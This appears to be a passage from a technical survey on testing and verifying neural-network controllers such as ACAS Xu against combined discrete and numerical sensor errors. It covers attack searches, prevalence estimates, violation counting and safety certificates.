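For whole runs, the definition of a joint failure must also cover changes at different moments, such as a false flag at second 10 and a distance error at second 20. In the weaker sense, a run contains a joint failure if a particular sequence of discrete and numerical changes makes it unsafe, but the run is safe when either all the discrete changes or all the numerical changes are removed. The stronger sense also requires that no sequence of only discrete or only numerical changes makes the run unsafe within the same limits per step and per run.

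This differs from a measure of interaction in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026). The paper studies teams of controllers in which some members receive falsified numerical observations. Its measure is the safety cost added by changing several members' actions together, minus the sum of the safety costs added by changing each alone. For the lost margin in the earlier linear example A, this measure would be zero, because the losses of 0.6 and 0.45 add up. The two changes still cause a failure together, so a tester cannot use this measure to rule out joint failures.

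### How a wrong advisory carries an error forward

Each ACAS Xu advisory determines which network is used next, so a wrong advisory can affect later decisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) models whole runs with this feedback included and a new advisory every second.

A simplified controller shows how a brief error can have lasting effects. It calculates g = x + 0.5m, where x depends on the positions of the aircraft and m is 1 if the last advisory was a right turn and −1 if it was a left turn. The controller turns right if g is above zero and left otherwise. The true values are x = −0.6 and m = −1, and the correct action is a left turn.

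| Observed m | Observed x | g | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true) | −0.6 (true) | −1.1 | left |
| 1 (false) | −0.6 (true) | −0.1 | left |
| −1 (true) | −0.4 (false) | −0.9 | left |
| 1 (false) | −0.4 (false) | 0.1 | right |

One second later, both observations are accurate again. But the last advisory really was a right turn, so the true value of m is now 1. If the turn has raised x to −0.45, g is 0.05 and the controller turns right again. If x has risen only to −0.55, g is −0.05 and the controller switches back to a left turn. The same wrong decision can therefore cause a lasting wrong turn or a one-second detour, depending on how the aircraft responds.

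The lasting turn uses only one discrete change, however long it continues. A monitor that compares the stored advisory with the one issued would detect the false value in the first second but find no mismatch afterwards.

A tester must also check that the run is safe without any false input, because a collision that would have happened anyway doesn't show that the false input caused harm. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, and the prototype networks still caused near mid-air collisions in about 17 of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude. A search backwards from the collisions usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the controller turned it back.

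A few seconds before another of these collisions, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Both values describe the same direction, so a tiny sensor error near this angle can move the network's input across its whole range. A limit of ε = 0.01 on the input would exclude this error, so the tester has to limit the error in the physical angle and then convert the result into the network's input.

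### The least noise that leads to an unsafe state

For a controller with a few separate actions, a tree search can find the smallest sensor error that makes a run unsafe, instead of trying attacks and hoping that one is strong enough. It works as follows:

1. Start from a given state and list the actions the controller could take.
2. For each action, calculate the smallest numerical error that would make the controller choose it. The action it would choose anyway needs no error.
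3. Calculate the state that each action leads to.
4. Rate each path by the largest error it has needed at any step, and continue from the path with the lowest rating.
5. Stop when that path reaches an unsafe state.

A path with a smaller error would have come first, so the result is the minimum for that starting state and length of run. A verification tool carries out step 2 by testing larger and smaller limits until it has narrowed down the error to 0.01 percent of the input's range. If the search stops early, it still gives a level of noise below which no run of that length is unsafe. (The section on certificates covers other proofs for whole runs.)

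The search can also run backwards from a collision, which suits ACAS Xu because it has far fewer collision states than starting states. With a uniform grid of collision points, the smallest error that led to a collision was 0.63 percent of the range of the inputs. Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the points, found a minimum of 0.65 percent, so the guarantee applies to each point tested but not to the points in between.

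The other three systems were simulations of formation flying, balancing a pole on a cart, and landing on the moon. In formation flying, the smallest error was 7.1 percent of the input ranges, or less than 100 feet in position. For the pole, it was 1.6 percent over at most 15 steps. The lander crashed from many starting states without noise, and from others only with noise.

In most of the unsafe runs for ACAS Xu and formation flying, more than 75 percent of the steps needed an error. Most of the unsafe runs for the pole and the lander needed one in less than half of the steps. No run in any of the four systems became unsafe through an error at a single step. However, the search minimises the size of the largest error, not the number of errors, so it favours small errors spread over many steps. The results therefore do not show that a single large error is harmless.

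In the tests with the pole, two gradient-based attacks first succeeded at errors of 13.2 and 14.7 percent. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65 percent, close to the true minimum, but needed 2.5 percent to succeed every time. A tester who used only the gradient-based attacks with a limit of 10 percent would have wrongly concluded that the controller was safe.

All of these errors were numerical. For ACAS Xu, they affected the measured positions and headings, while the speeds stayed fixed and the previous advisory was always correct. When only the angle to the intruder could be wrong, a collision needed an error of about 5 degrees, or 1.38 percent of the angle's range. When all three inputs could be wrong, 0.63 percent was enough. If both figures cover the same collision points, an error of 1 percent can cause a collision when it affects all three inputs,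 but not when it affects only this angle.

The same search could identify joint failures. The tester would run it once with true flags to find ε₀, the smallest numerical error that causes a collision, and again with up to D false flags allowed in the whole run to find the corresponding error, ε₁. In the second search, step 2 would also consider the networks that a false flag selects, and the tester would track the number of false flags used on each path. If ε₁ is zero, false flags alone can cause a collision. If ε₁ is above zero but below ε₀, every numerical limit from ε₁ up to but not including ε₀ allows a joint failure in the stronger sense. With ε₀ = 0.63 percent and a hypothetical ε₁ of 0.4 percent, a test at 0.5 percent would find a joint failure, but a test at 0.7 percent would not, because numerical errors alone would cause a collision.

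### Attacks on controllers trained for safety

The tree soon becomes too large when runs are long or the actions vary continuously. Researchers then use attacks, which find unsafe runs but cannot rule them out. Some attacks target safe reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to earn as much reward as possible while keeping expected safety violations below a limit.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such controllers that needs no access to their networks. The attacker starts with 20 recorded safe runs for each controller and practises in a similar environment. The attacker uses this data to train three models: a substitute for the controller, a predictor of the next observation, and a scorer of how far that observation departs from safe behaviour.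 At every step of the real run, the attacker uses these models to find a harmful false observation in 25 gradient steps, then passes it to the real controller.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks with three budgets each. The table shows the mean cost over 50 runs at the largest budget in the main comparison. The cost is the number of steps with a violation, such as speeding or leaving a permitted area.

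| Task | ε | Cost without attack | Cost with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a circle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car on a straight course | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| Drone in a circle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| Drone on a straight course | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| Driving (MetaDrive) | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

The first four tasks last at most 300 steps, and on the straight course the car and the drone each broke a rule in more than 250 of them. The two smaller budgets were 0.05 and 0.10 for these two tasks and for the car in a circle, 0.01 and 0.02 for the drone in a circle, and 0.003 and 0.005 for driving. Each budget ε limits the change to every numerical input at every step, in that task's units, so a smaller ε on one task does not necessarily mean a weaker attack than a larger ε on another. In three of the 15 combinations of task and budget, random noise did more harm than the attack,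 so these costs are not worst cases.

For the drone in a circle, doubling the budget ε from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the mean cost from 54.8 to 43.2. The mean cost can fall even as control becomes less safe, because a run that ends in a crash after 50 steps cannot accumulate many violations. Between the smallest budget of 0.01 and a budget of 0.20, the violations per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4 to 94 percent. On MetaDrive, collisions and leaving the road add nothing to the cost. A report therefore needs to include the violations per step and the share of runs that ended early as well as the total cost.

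Fan and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of the attack on a small wheeled robot by counting every step that the robot missed after leaving the track as a violation. With ε = 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 5 under random noise of the same size and none of 20 without an attack. The attack altered the compressed camera image and the measured speed and turning rate inside the controller's software, rather than anything in front of the camera.

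### Why reward can hide the loss of safety

On MetaDrive, the attack with the largest budget lowered the reward by only 4 percent, from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7, but raised the cost from 0.01 to 11.93. On the drone's straight course, increasing the attack budget raised the cost from 9 to 256 and also raised the reward from 829 to 964. Both rewards were below the 1,137 the drone earned without an attack, but the more dangerous attack would have looked milder to anyone monitoring only the reward.

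Breaking a safety rule often increases a controller's reward. For example, a car rewarded for speed can earn more by exceeding the limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this by trying to maximise the controller's reward. In one driving task, it raised the reward from 561 to 625 and the safety cost from 0.16 to 184. An attack that changed the actions as much as possible lowered the reward but often did little damage to safety, because it could keep the robot away from dangerous areas.

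Liu and colleagues also derived upper limits on the added cost. L is the fastest rate at which the action probabilities change with the observation, C is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next. One false observation followed by normal running adds at most

2Lε(pC + γC / (1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and Lε = 0.01, this is at most 2C. At the same values, their formula for perturbation at every step gives more than 900C, which is not a useful guarantee because the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100C. These limits cover only numerical changes, and they fail at the decision boundary of a controller that switches abruptly, because L is infinite there.

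### An older result from a battery controller

In the battery study by Broda-Milian and colleagues, the earlier example of wrong actions that do little harm, the controller chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging. An attack changed about 99 percent of its actions, but electricity consumption rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 is the consumption without a controller. Many of the wrong actions changed the rate of charging only slightly. The study dates from 2024 and covers one simulated building, so its figures don't show how current controllers would perform.

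A second controller could choose any rate. An ordinary attack reversed charging and discharging in 27 percent of its steps and raised consumption to 1.02. With the same limit on the input errors, an attack aimed at reversals caused them in 95.7 percent of steps and raised consumption to 1.24.

Broda-Milian and colleagues also trained the same algorithm, PPO, with discrete and with continuous actions. An attack using small input errors chosen to be hard to detect added 0.025 to consumption with discrete actions and 0.104 with continuous ones, so discrete actions cut the effect by about three-fourths. They cut the effect on daily peaks by only about a third, and the effect on sudden changes in demand by only 9 percent. Actions are outputs, and the attack changed numerical inputs, so the result does not show whether discrete inputs make a controller more or less robust.

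### Replaying a joint failure through the full simulation

Suppose a search has found a false advisory and a distance error that cause an unsafe action only together. The following procedure shows whether they also make the run unsafe:

1. Run the encounter to its end with accurate observations. If it is unsafe, choose another encounter.
2. Return to the moment just before the false observation. Restore the simulator's state, its random numbers and everything the controller has stored.
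3. Start four runs from there: one with accurate observations, one with the false advisory, one with the distance error and one with both. Keep the timing and duration of each change the same.
4. When the changes end, return to accurate observations. The previous advisory must be the one the controller really issued in that run, even if it was wrong.
5. Continue each run until the encounter is over. Record the smallest separation, the first unsafe state, the violations per step and whether the run ended early.
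6. Repeat the comparison with changes allowed at every step, and search separately for the most harmful sequence in each of the three altered conditions.
7. Repeat any unsafe run in the most accurate simulation available. Bak and Tran found candidates in a version of ACAS Xu with rounded inputs, then ran them again with the original inputs.

*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) uses a similar design to compare ways of recovering from errors. Experimenters shift a robot's gripper or an object once during a run, then let the robot continue. Every recovery method is tested with the same task, starting state, instruction, shift size and timing. To study failures from combined discrete and numerical input changes, the tester would replace the shift with false observations.

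Step 2 includes restoring the controller's memory, which is easy to overlook. *RoboRecover* (2026) reaches the chosen moment by replaying recorded actions, then resets the controller's history. That makes sense for comparing different controllers from the same state, but in a test of one controller, erasing its last choice would add another discrete change to all four runs.

Step 6 needs new searches because the runs soon diverge. A distance error that was harmful on the combined run's path may be harmless 20 seconds later on a different path. If the tester reused the combined run's errors in the run that has no false advisories, that run could stay safe merely because the errors were found for a different path.

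The table gives the smallest separation, in feet, for two invented encounters in which the pair caused an unsafe action.

| Run | Encounter C | Encounter D |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate observations | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| False advisory | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Distance error | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Both | 420 | 1,300 |

Only encounter C has a joint failure over the whole run, because only its combined run comes within 500 feet. In encounter D, the controller recovered from the wrong action, but the two changes together still reduced the separation by 800 feet. If the reductions stay about the same, an encounter that starts with 1,200 feet of separation would remain safe under either change alone but end in a near mid-air collision under both together.

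## Estimating how common joint failures are

Replaying a failing pair of changes shows that one encounter is dangerous, but not how many others are. A figure for the whole controller can measure either of two things, and their values can be 100 percent and less than a thousandth of a percent for the same controller.

### Two kinds of prevalence

State prevalence is the share of states in which at least one combination of changes within the budget causes a joint failure. It measures exposure to an attacker who can find the worst combination in every state. Pair prevalence is the share of random draws that fail, where each draw combines a state, a discrete change and a numerical change. It measures exposure to coincident faults if the draws follow the real distribution of those faults.

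The two are linked:

pair prevalence = state prevalence × average share of failing pairs in the affected states.

Suppose a controller has five numerical inputs and four possible false flags. In every state, one of the four flags causes a joint failure, but only if every numerical input is in the worst tenth of its permitted range. The state prevalence is 100 percent, but the pair prevalence is 1/4 × 0.1⁵, or one in 400,000. A sixth numerical input with the same condition would reduce the pair prevalence to one in four million and leave the state prevalence at 100 percent. The difference can therefore be enormous for a robot that reads thousands of pixel values.

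The last factor in the formula is at most 1, so pair prevalence is never higher than state prevalence. Random testing therefore gives a lower bound on state prevalence, but this bound is often far too low to be useful.

### Where the states come from

Both figures depend on which states the tester uses. The tester can set a minimum and maximum for every input and sample uniformly from the resulting box, or record states from real or simulated runs.

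Suppose joint failures occur in 40 percent of the states near one decision boundary and nowhere else, and these states make up 5 percent of the box. The state prevalence in the box is then 2 percent. If recorded runs spend 0.1 percent of their time near that boundary, the figure for those runs is 0.04 percent. A system that normally slides along a boundary, like the voltage converter described earlier, might spend half its time there, which would make the figure 20 percent.

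Sampling states from a box is better for comparing two controllers, because both face the same states. States from recorded runs give a better estimate of the risk in operation, but they depend on the controller and on any disturbances. An adversary that acts at every step can steer the system into states that normal runs rarely reach, so testing against one also requires states from disturbed runs.

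### How prevalence changes with the budget

The linear model shows why a single prevalence figure can mislead. Suppose the margins of a controller's states are spread evenly from 0 to 4. A false flag always lowers the margin by 0.6, and numerical changes lower it by up to 1.5ε, as in example A. A joint failure in the stronger sense occurs only when the margin is between the larger of these two losses and their sum.

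| ε | Numerical loss | States that fail under one kind of change | States with a joint failure | All states that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.225 | 15% | 5.6% | 20.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 15% | 11.25% | 26.25% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 22.5% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 2.4 | 3.6 | 90% | 10% | 100% |

At small ε, the flag change reduces the margin more than the numerical changes do. The band of joint failures starts at a margin of 0.6 and is as wide as the numerical loss, so it widens as ε grows. Once the numerical loss exceeds 0.6, the band starts at the numerical loss and is always 0.6 wide. The share of joint failures then stays at 15 percent while the band moves towards larger margins, and the states below the band fail under numerical changes alone. When the numerical loss passes 3.4, the upper end of the band exceeds the largest margin, 4, and the share falls. It reaches zero at a loss of 4, because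 numerical changes alone then cause failure in every state.

Fewer joint failures at a larger budget can therefore mean a worse controller. In the last row, only 10 percent of states have a joint failure, but no state is safe. The same problem can arise when comparing two controllers at the same budget. At ε = 0.6, a second controller with weights four times as large would have a numerical loss of 3.6. It would have joint failures in 10 percent of states, compared with 15 percent for the first controller, but it would be safe in no states, while the first is safe in 62.5 percent. A report therefore needs to include all three shares at every budget.

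Real margins rarely have an even distribution. If F(m) is the share of states with a margin below m, and the losses D and N are the same in every state, the share of joint failures is

F(D + N) − F(max(D, N)).

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) makes a similar calculation for text classifiers. It divides each text's margin by the classifier's local sensitivity to paraphrases. In the paper's linear approximation, a text is open to attack at budget η if this adjusted margin is below η, so one sample of margins gives an estimate of the share of vulnerable texts at every budget. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 1,000 sampled texts are enough to estimate that share to within 4.3 percentage points at all budgets simultaneously, with 95 percent confidence. The study covers only paraphrases, which are discrete changes.

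A controller's losses vary by state and by flag, so a tester usually has to examine each state separately.

### Counting unsafe inputs exactly

Ordinary verification shows only whether any input in a region breaks the safety rule. Of two networks that fail, one may have a single tiny unsafe area and the other many large ones. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) instead ask how many inputs break the rule.

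Given a network N, a condition P that defines the input region, and a condition Q that is true when the output is unsafe, the task is to count the inputs x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true. Dividing this count by the number of inputs in the region gives the violation rate. For continuous inputs, one can compare volumes instead or round the inputs to a fixed number of decimals.

Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier repeatedly:

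1. Ask the verifier whether the region contains an unsafe input. If not, its count is zero.
2. If it does, ask whether the region also contains a safe input. If not, every input in the region counts.
3. If the region contains both, cut it in half and start again with each half.
4. Add up the counts.

Their small example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and one output, which should never be negative. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the two hidden units receive 5 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is −5, which is unsafe. An ordinary verifier would stop at this one counterexample. If each input is rounded to two decimals, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs, and the algorithm finds that 8,951 of them are unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7 percent.

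Exact counting is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Even finding one solution can take exponential time with every known method. In the 2023 experiments, exact counts took 196 to 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units. Counts for networks with five inputs and for the ACAS Xu networks did not finish within 24 hours.

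### Approximate counts and guaranteed bounds

The same paper introduces a faster method, CountingProVe. It samples some unsafe inputs, cuts the region at their median, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the region is small enough to count the unsafe inputs exactly. Each cut keeps any given unsafe input with probability 1/2, so doubling the final count once for each cut gives the right total on average, even if the cuts split the unsafe inputs unevenly.

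A single estimate can still be far too high. CountingProVe therefore divides it by 2^β, for a small positive β. By Markov's inequality, the result exceeds the true count with a probability below 2^(−β). The method repeats this t times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high with a probability below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this bound is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. Running the method on the safe inputs and subtracting the result from the total gives an upper bound on the unsafe ones.

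*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a companion method, ε-ProVe, that also finds where the safe inputs lie. The method samples 3,500 inputs in each region. It classifies the region as safe if all of them are safe and as unsafe if all are unsafe, and otherwise cuts the region in half. With 99.9 percent confidence, at least 99.5 percent of every region classified as safe is safe. Joint failures may occupy less than the remaining 0.5 percent, so a region classified as safe could still contain them.

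The table compares results for one ACAS Xu network and the property from *Reluplex* about distant, slow intruders. The times come from different computers.

| Method | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | no result | more than 24 hours |
| CountingProVe | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 minutes |
| ε-ProVe | at most about 3.0% | 26.9 seconds |
| One million random inputs | 0.75% | 0.6 seconds |

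Plain sampling gives by far the most precise figure, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points, and takes less than a second. The more elaborate methods have little advantage when the tester needs only a single rate and the network runs this fast. ε-ProVe is useful when the tester also needs to know where the unsafe inputs are. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) similarly uses approximate regions to find unsafe states to train on, but relies on a formal verifier for the final guarantee.

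Other successors give bounds that hold with certainty instead of with 99 percent confidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the inputs into boxes and calculates the range of outputs for each box. The total probability of the boxes that are certainly unsafe is a lower bound on the violation rate. Adding the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. The method then splits the most probable undecided boxes, and the tester can stop whenever the bounds are close enough. It works with many uneven input distributions. On an ACAS Xu robustness problem, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method.

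Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume normally distributed inputs and use samples near the safety boundary to choose the splits, which leaves large boxes elsewhere. On nine ACAS Xu networks, their upper and lower bounds differed by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, while a basic splitting method reached the two-hour limit on all nine. Their rates do not match those in the table because they count any choice of "clear of conflict" as unsafe, whereas the original property is violated only when "clear of conflict" gets the worst score.

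The method's limits are clearer on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, three of which are the previous control actions. The gap there ranged from 8 to 65 points, and a 65-point gap makes the estimate of the safe share of little use. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits on the values that enter the network's hidden units.

### One count for each discrete value

A flag can't be cut in half like a numerical range, because it has no values in between. The simplest solution is to fix the discrete inputs, count over the numerical ones, and repeat for every permitted combination. For ACAS Xu with the vertical time fixed, this takes five counts, one for the true advisory and one for each of the four false ones.

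The tester then averages the violation rates, weighting each by how often its false value occurs. Suppose the rates under the four false advisories are 0, 0, 0.2 and 3 percent. If all four are equally likely, the average is 0.8 percent. If the fourth accounts for 1 percent of false advisories and the others for 33 percent each, the average is about 0.1 percent. The counts don't depend on the weights, so the tester can change the weights later without counting again.

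Letting the algorithm split the categories too can save time when there are many values. Boetius and colleagues create one branch in which a category has a particular value and another in which it has any other value. If the second branch is proven safe, one calculation covers all the remaining values. This requires a network that receives the category as an input. In the ACAS Xu array, the advisory selects the network, so each advisory needs a separate count.

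These counts cover all unsafe inputs under a false flag, including those that are unsafe under the true flag as well. To count joint failures, the tester can join two ACAS Xu networks into one larger network that gives both the same five numbers:

1. Choose a state in which the networks for the true and the false advisory both act safely on the true numbers.
2. Let the input region be all numbers within ε of the true ones.
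3. Define a violation as an input on which the network for the false advisory acts unsafely and the network for the true advisory acts safely. Judge both actions against the true state.
4. Count the violations.

The resulting rate is the share of numerical shifts that, combined with this false advisory, form a joint failure in the weaker sense. For the stronger sense, the tester must also show that every other false advisory is safe with the true numbers, and that the network for the true advisory is safe throughout the region. The larger network takes longer to verify, so the bounds from the previous section are more practical here than an exact count.

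### The adversarial rate of trained policies

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied the violation rate to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They call the result the adversarial rate and calculate it separately for different parts of the input space.

Their main example is an agent that moves across a grid towards a target. It has eight inputs: two for its own position, two for the target's position, and four yes-or-no sensors that detect obstacles in neighbouring cells. An action is unsafe if it moves the agent towards a detected obstacle. These inputs would suit a test for joint failures, but the researchers altered only the agent's position reading, by up to half a cell in each direction. The sensors were always correct, so the discrete budget was zero.

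One of their maps illustrates the difference between the two kinds of prevalence. It gives one controller's adversarial rate, at one point in its training, for each of the grid's 64 cells. The rate was above zero in 62 cells but averaged only about 0.02 percent over all 64. If each cell counts as one state, position errors could cause an unsafe action in at least 62 of the 64 states, although almost no randomly chosen error would.

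Corsi and colleagues also tested 25 controllers in ordinary runs, with about 120,000 actions each, and recorded no collisions, although the adversarial rates were 0.05 to 0.09 percent. When they started runs near the unsafe inputs that verification had found, 1.1 to 2.1 percent ended in a collision. They conclude that verification can find unsafe inputs that even extensive random sampling misses.

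The lack of collisions is more likely due to the runs seldom reaching the inputs on which the controller failed than to the size of the sample. At a rate of 0.05 percent, 120,000 inputs drawn evenly from the verified region would include about 60 unsafe ones. Even if the agent was next to an obstacle in only a tenth of its steps, the expected number would be about six. If the steps were independent, the chance of seeing none would then be about one in 400. Sampling evenly from the region would probably have found unsafe inputs within a few thousand draws.

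The second example was a wheeled robot with 15 distance readings and two inputs for the position of its target. The adversarial rates of five controllers ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 percent. The robot collided in 1 to 2 percent of ordinary runs and in 17 to 23 percent of runs that started near unsafe inputs. The starting points found for one controller did not make the other four collide more often, even though all five were trained the same way. In the grid example, the unsafe areas also moved between versions of a controller only 20 training updates apart. A prevalence figure therefore applies to one trained network and has to be measured again after retraining.

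Larger networks tended to have higher rates. For the wheeled robot, the average rose from 1.69 percent with two layers of 32 units to 4.59 percent with six layers of 256. Each average comes from only four controllers, and the rates varied widely among the smaller networks, so this is weak evidence for preferring a small network.

### Sampling and its margin of error

Sampling estimates the same quantity as counting. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that the violation rate is 1 minus the probability that a randomly altered input is safe. To sample joint failures in the weaker sense, a tester draws a state, a discrete change and a numerical change, then checks the pair of changes with the four evaluations described earlier.

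If k of n independent draws fail, the estimated pair prevalence is p = k/n, and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 300 failures in 3,000 draws, this formula gives 10 percent, plus or minus 1.1 points. It is inaccurate when there are few failures. With 6 failures in 3,000 draws, it gives 0.04 to 0.36 percent, while an exact calculation gives 0.07 to 0.44 percent. With no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, although a sample without failures doesn't prove that failures never occur.

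A test that finds no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a bound of about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Zero failures in 3,000 draws therefore still allows a rate of about 0.1 percent, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. ε-ProVe uses the same formula to set its sample size.

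The draws must be independent, but states from the same encounter are not. If 3,000 states come from 50 encounters of 60 seconds each, the tester may learn little more from them than from 50 independent states, and zero failures in 50 independent draws is consistent with a failure rate of 5.8 percent. Drawing one state from each of 3,000 encounters avoids this problem.

Estimating state prevalence, the share of states with at least one failing pair of discrete and numerical changes, requires searching for a failing pair in each sampled state. Testing one random pair per state can greatly underestimate it. If every state has one failing pair among 400,000, 3,000 random draws have less than a 1 percent chance of finding a failure, even though the prevalence is 100 percent.

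### Sampling each discrete combination separately

Random draws can leave some discrete combinations undertested. Ten yes-or-no inputs with at most two changes give 56 combinations: 1 with no change, 10 with one and 45 with two. If 3,000 draws cover them evenly, each combination receives about 54. A combination that fails in 2 percent of numerical draws would then show no failures about a third of the time.

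Drawing observations at the real fault rates is worse because joint faults are so rare. If each flag is independently wrong once in 1,000 decisions, both flags in any given pair are wrong about once in a million decisions. A tester could draw a million observations and see each pair fail only once, with a single set of numerical errors.

Sampling each combination separately and weighting the results afterwards is better. This takes 3,000 draws for each of the 56 combinations, or 168,000 in total. If none fails, the tester can be 95 percent confident that any given combination has a failure rate below 0.1 percent. Confidence that all 56 rates are below 0.1 percent is lower, because testing more combinations makes it more likely that at least one passed by luck. Reaching 95 percent confidence for all of them together takes about 7,000 draws per combination without a failure, or roughly 390,000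 in total.

### Failures too rare for plain sampling

When failures are very rare, the tester can use importance sampling, which means drawing harmful changes more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose that distance errors are normally distributed and that, under a certain false flag, the controller fails whenever the error exceeds four standard deviations. The probability of an error that large is about 0.003 percent, so 100,000 plain draws would produce about three failures.

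The tester instead draws errors from a normal distribution centred on four standard deviations, so about half of them cause a failure. Each error of z standard deviations that causes a failure gets the weight e^(8 − 4z), the ratio of its probability density under the real distribution to its density under the shifted one. Draws that don't cause a failure get a weight of zero. The average weight over all draws estimates the true failure probability. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 2 percent of that probability. Plain sampling would need about 70 million draws for the same precision.

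This works only if the tester knows roughly where the failures are. If there is a second unsafe area among errors in the opposite direction, samples from the new distribution will almost never fall in it. The estimate will then be too low, and its confidence interval will not account for the missed failures.

Multilevel splitting finds the unsafe area in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 random pairs of changes and keep the 100 with the lowest margins.
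2. Make small random changes to these 100 until there are again 1,000 pairs, all with margins below the highest of the 100. The changes must preserve the original distribution within that group.
3. Repeat until at least a tenth of the pairs are unsafe.
4. Multiply the share kept at each stage by the share that is unsafe at the end.

If five stages each keep a tenth and a tenth of the last group is unsafe, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Splitting takes thousands or tens of thousands of evaluations, whereas plain sampling needs about 100 million to produce 100 failures. Splitting depends on a margin that falls gradually. Where the margin is flat, as in the earlier ReLU example, the pairs with the lowest margins are no closer to a failure than the rest, and splitting does no better than plain sampling. A good choice for importance sampling is to centre draws on failures from earlier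 searches and add some from the original distribution in case the searches missed an area.

### Bounding state prevalence from both sides

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that one successful paraphrase proves that such a paraphrase exists, while a list of unsuccessful ones rules this out only if it covers the permitted neighbourhood closely enough. For a controller, a certificate can prove that a state is safe (see the next section). Searches therefore give a lower bound on the share of failing states, and certificates give an upper bound.

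For joint failures in the stronger sense, both bounds also depend on the single-change tests. Here is an invented result for 1,000 states, all safe with true inputs, at one budget.

| Result | States | Joint failure in the stronger sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate covers the whole joint budget | 620 | no |
| A search found a failure from one kind of change | 200 | no |
| A search found a joint failure, and proofs rule out failures from either kind alone | 60 | yes |
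| A search found a joint failure, with no single-change failure found but no proof | 30 | possible |
| No failure found, no certificate | 90 | possible |

The state prevalence in this sample is between 6 and 18 percent. Reporting only the 90 states in which the failure looks joint would give 9 percent and hide the uncertainty. A better search or a stronger verifier can narrow this range, but sampling more states cannot. If the 1,000 states are a random sample from a larger population, sampling error widens the range to about 4.6 to 20.5 percent.

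In the weaker sense, the range for the same sample is 9 to 38 percent. The 30 states without a proof now count, because the pair found in each is harmless when either part is missing. The 200 states with a single-change failure may also contain some other pair that fails only in combination.

Repeating the test at several budgets gives a band around the prevalence curve instead of a single range. Neither the counting studies nor Corsi and colleagues report such a curve for joint failures in a controller. The closest results are the adversarial rates, which measure only position errors.

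A tester can save work by using the same states at every budget. An unsafe combination found at ε = 0.3 is also allowed at ε = 0.6, and a certificate for ε = 0.6 also covers ε = 0.3. However, a joint failure at the smaller budget may not be joint at the larger one, because a single change may then be enough to cause a failure. The tester therefore has to repeat the single-change tests at the larger budget for every state that had a joint failure at the smaller one.

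## Proving that no joint failure exists within a budget

The direct way to prove that a controller is safe in a given state is to take the discrete inputs one combination at a time:

1. List every combination of discrete inputs that the budget (d, ε) allows, including the true one.
2. Hold one combination fixed and let the numerical inputs take any value within ε of the true ones.
3. Prove that every input in this region leads to an action that is safe in the true state.
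4. Repeat for the other combinations.

If all the proofs succeed, the state has no joint failure and no failure from either kind of change alone. ACAS Xu with the vertical time fixed needs five proofs, one for each network that the previous advisory could select.

Separate proofs for numbers and flags cover much less than a joint proof. They cover the region around the true numbers under the true advisory, and each of the four false advisories with exactly the true numbers. They don't cover false advisories combined with changed numbers, which is where joint failures lie.

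### How a verifier covers a region

A verifier calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes a common way to handle ReLU units. If a unit's input has the same sign throughout the region, the unit is linear there and needs no approximation. If the input can have either sign, the unit is undecided, and the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines.

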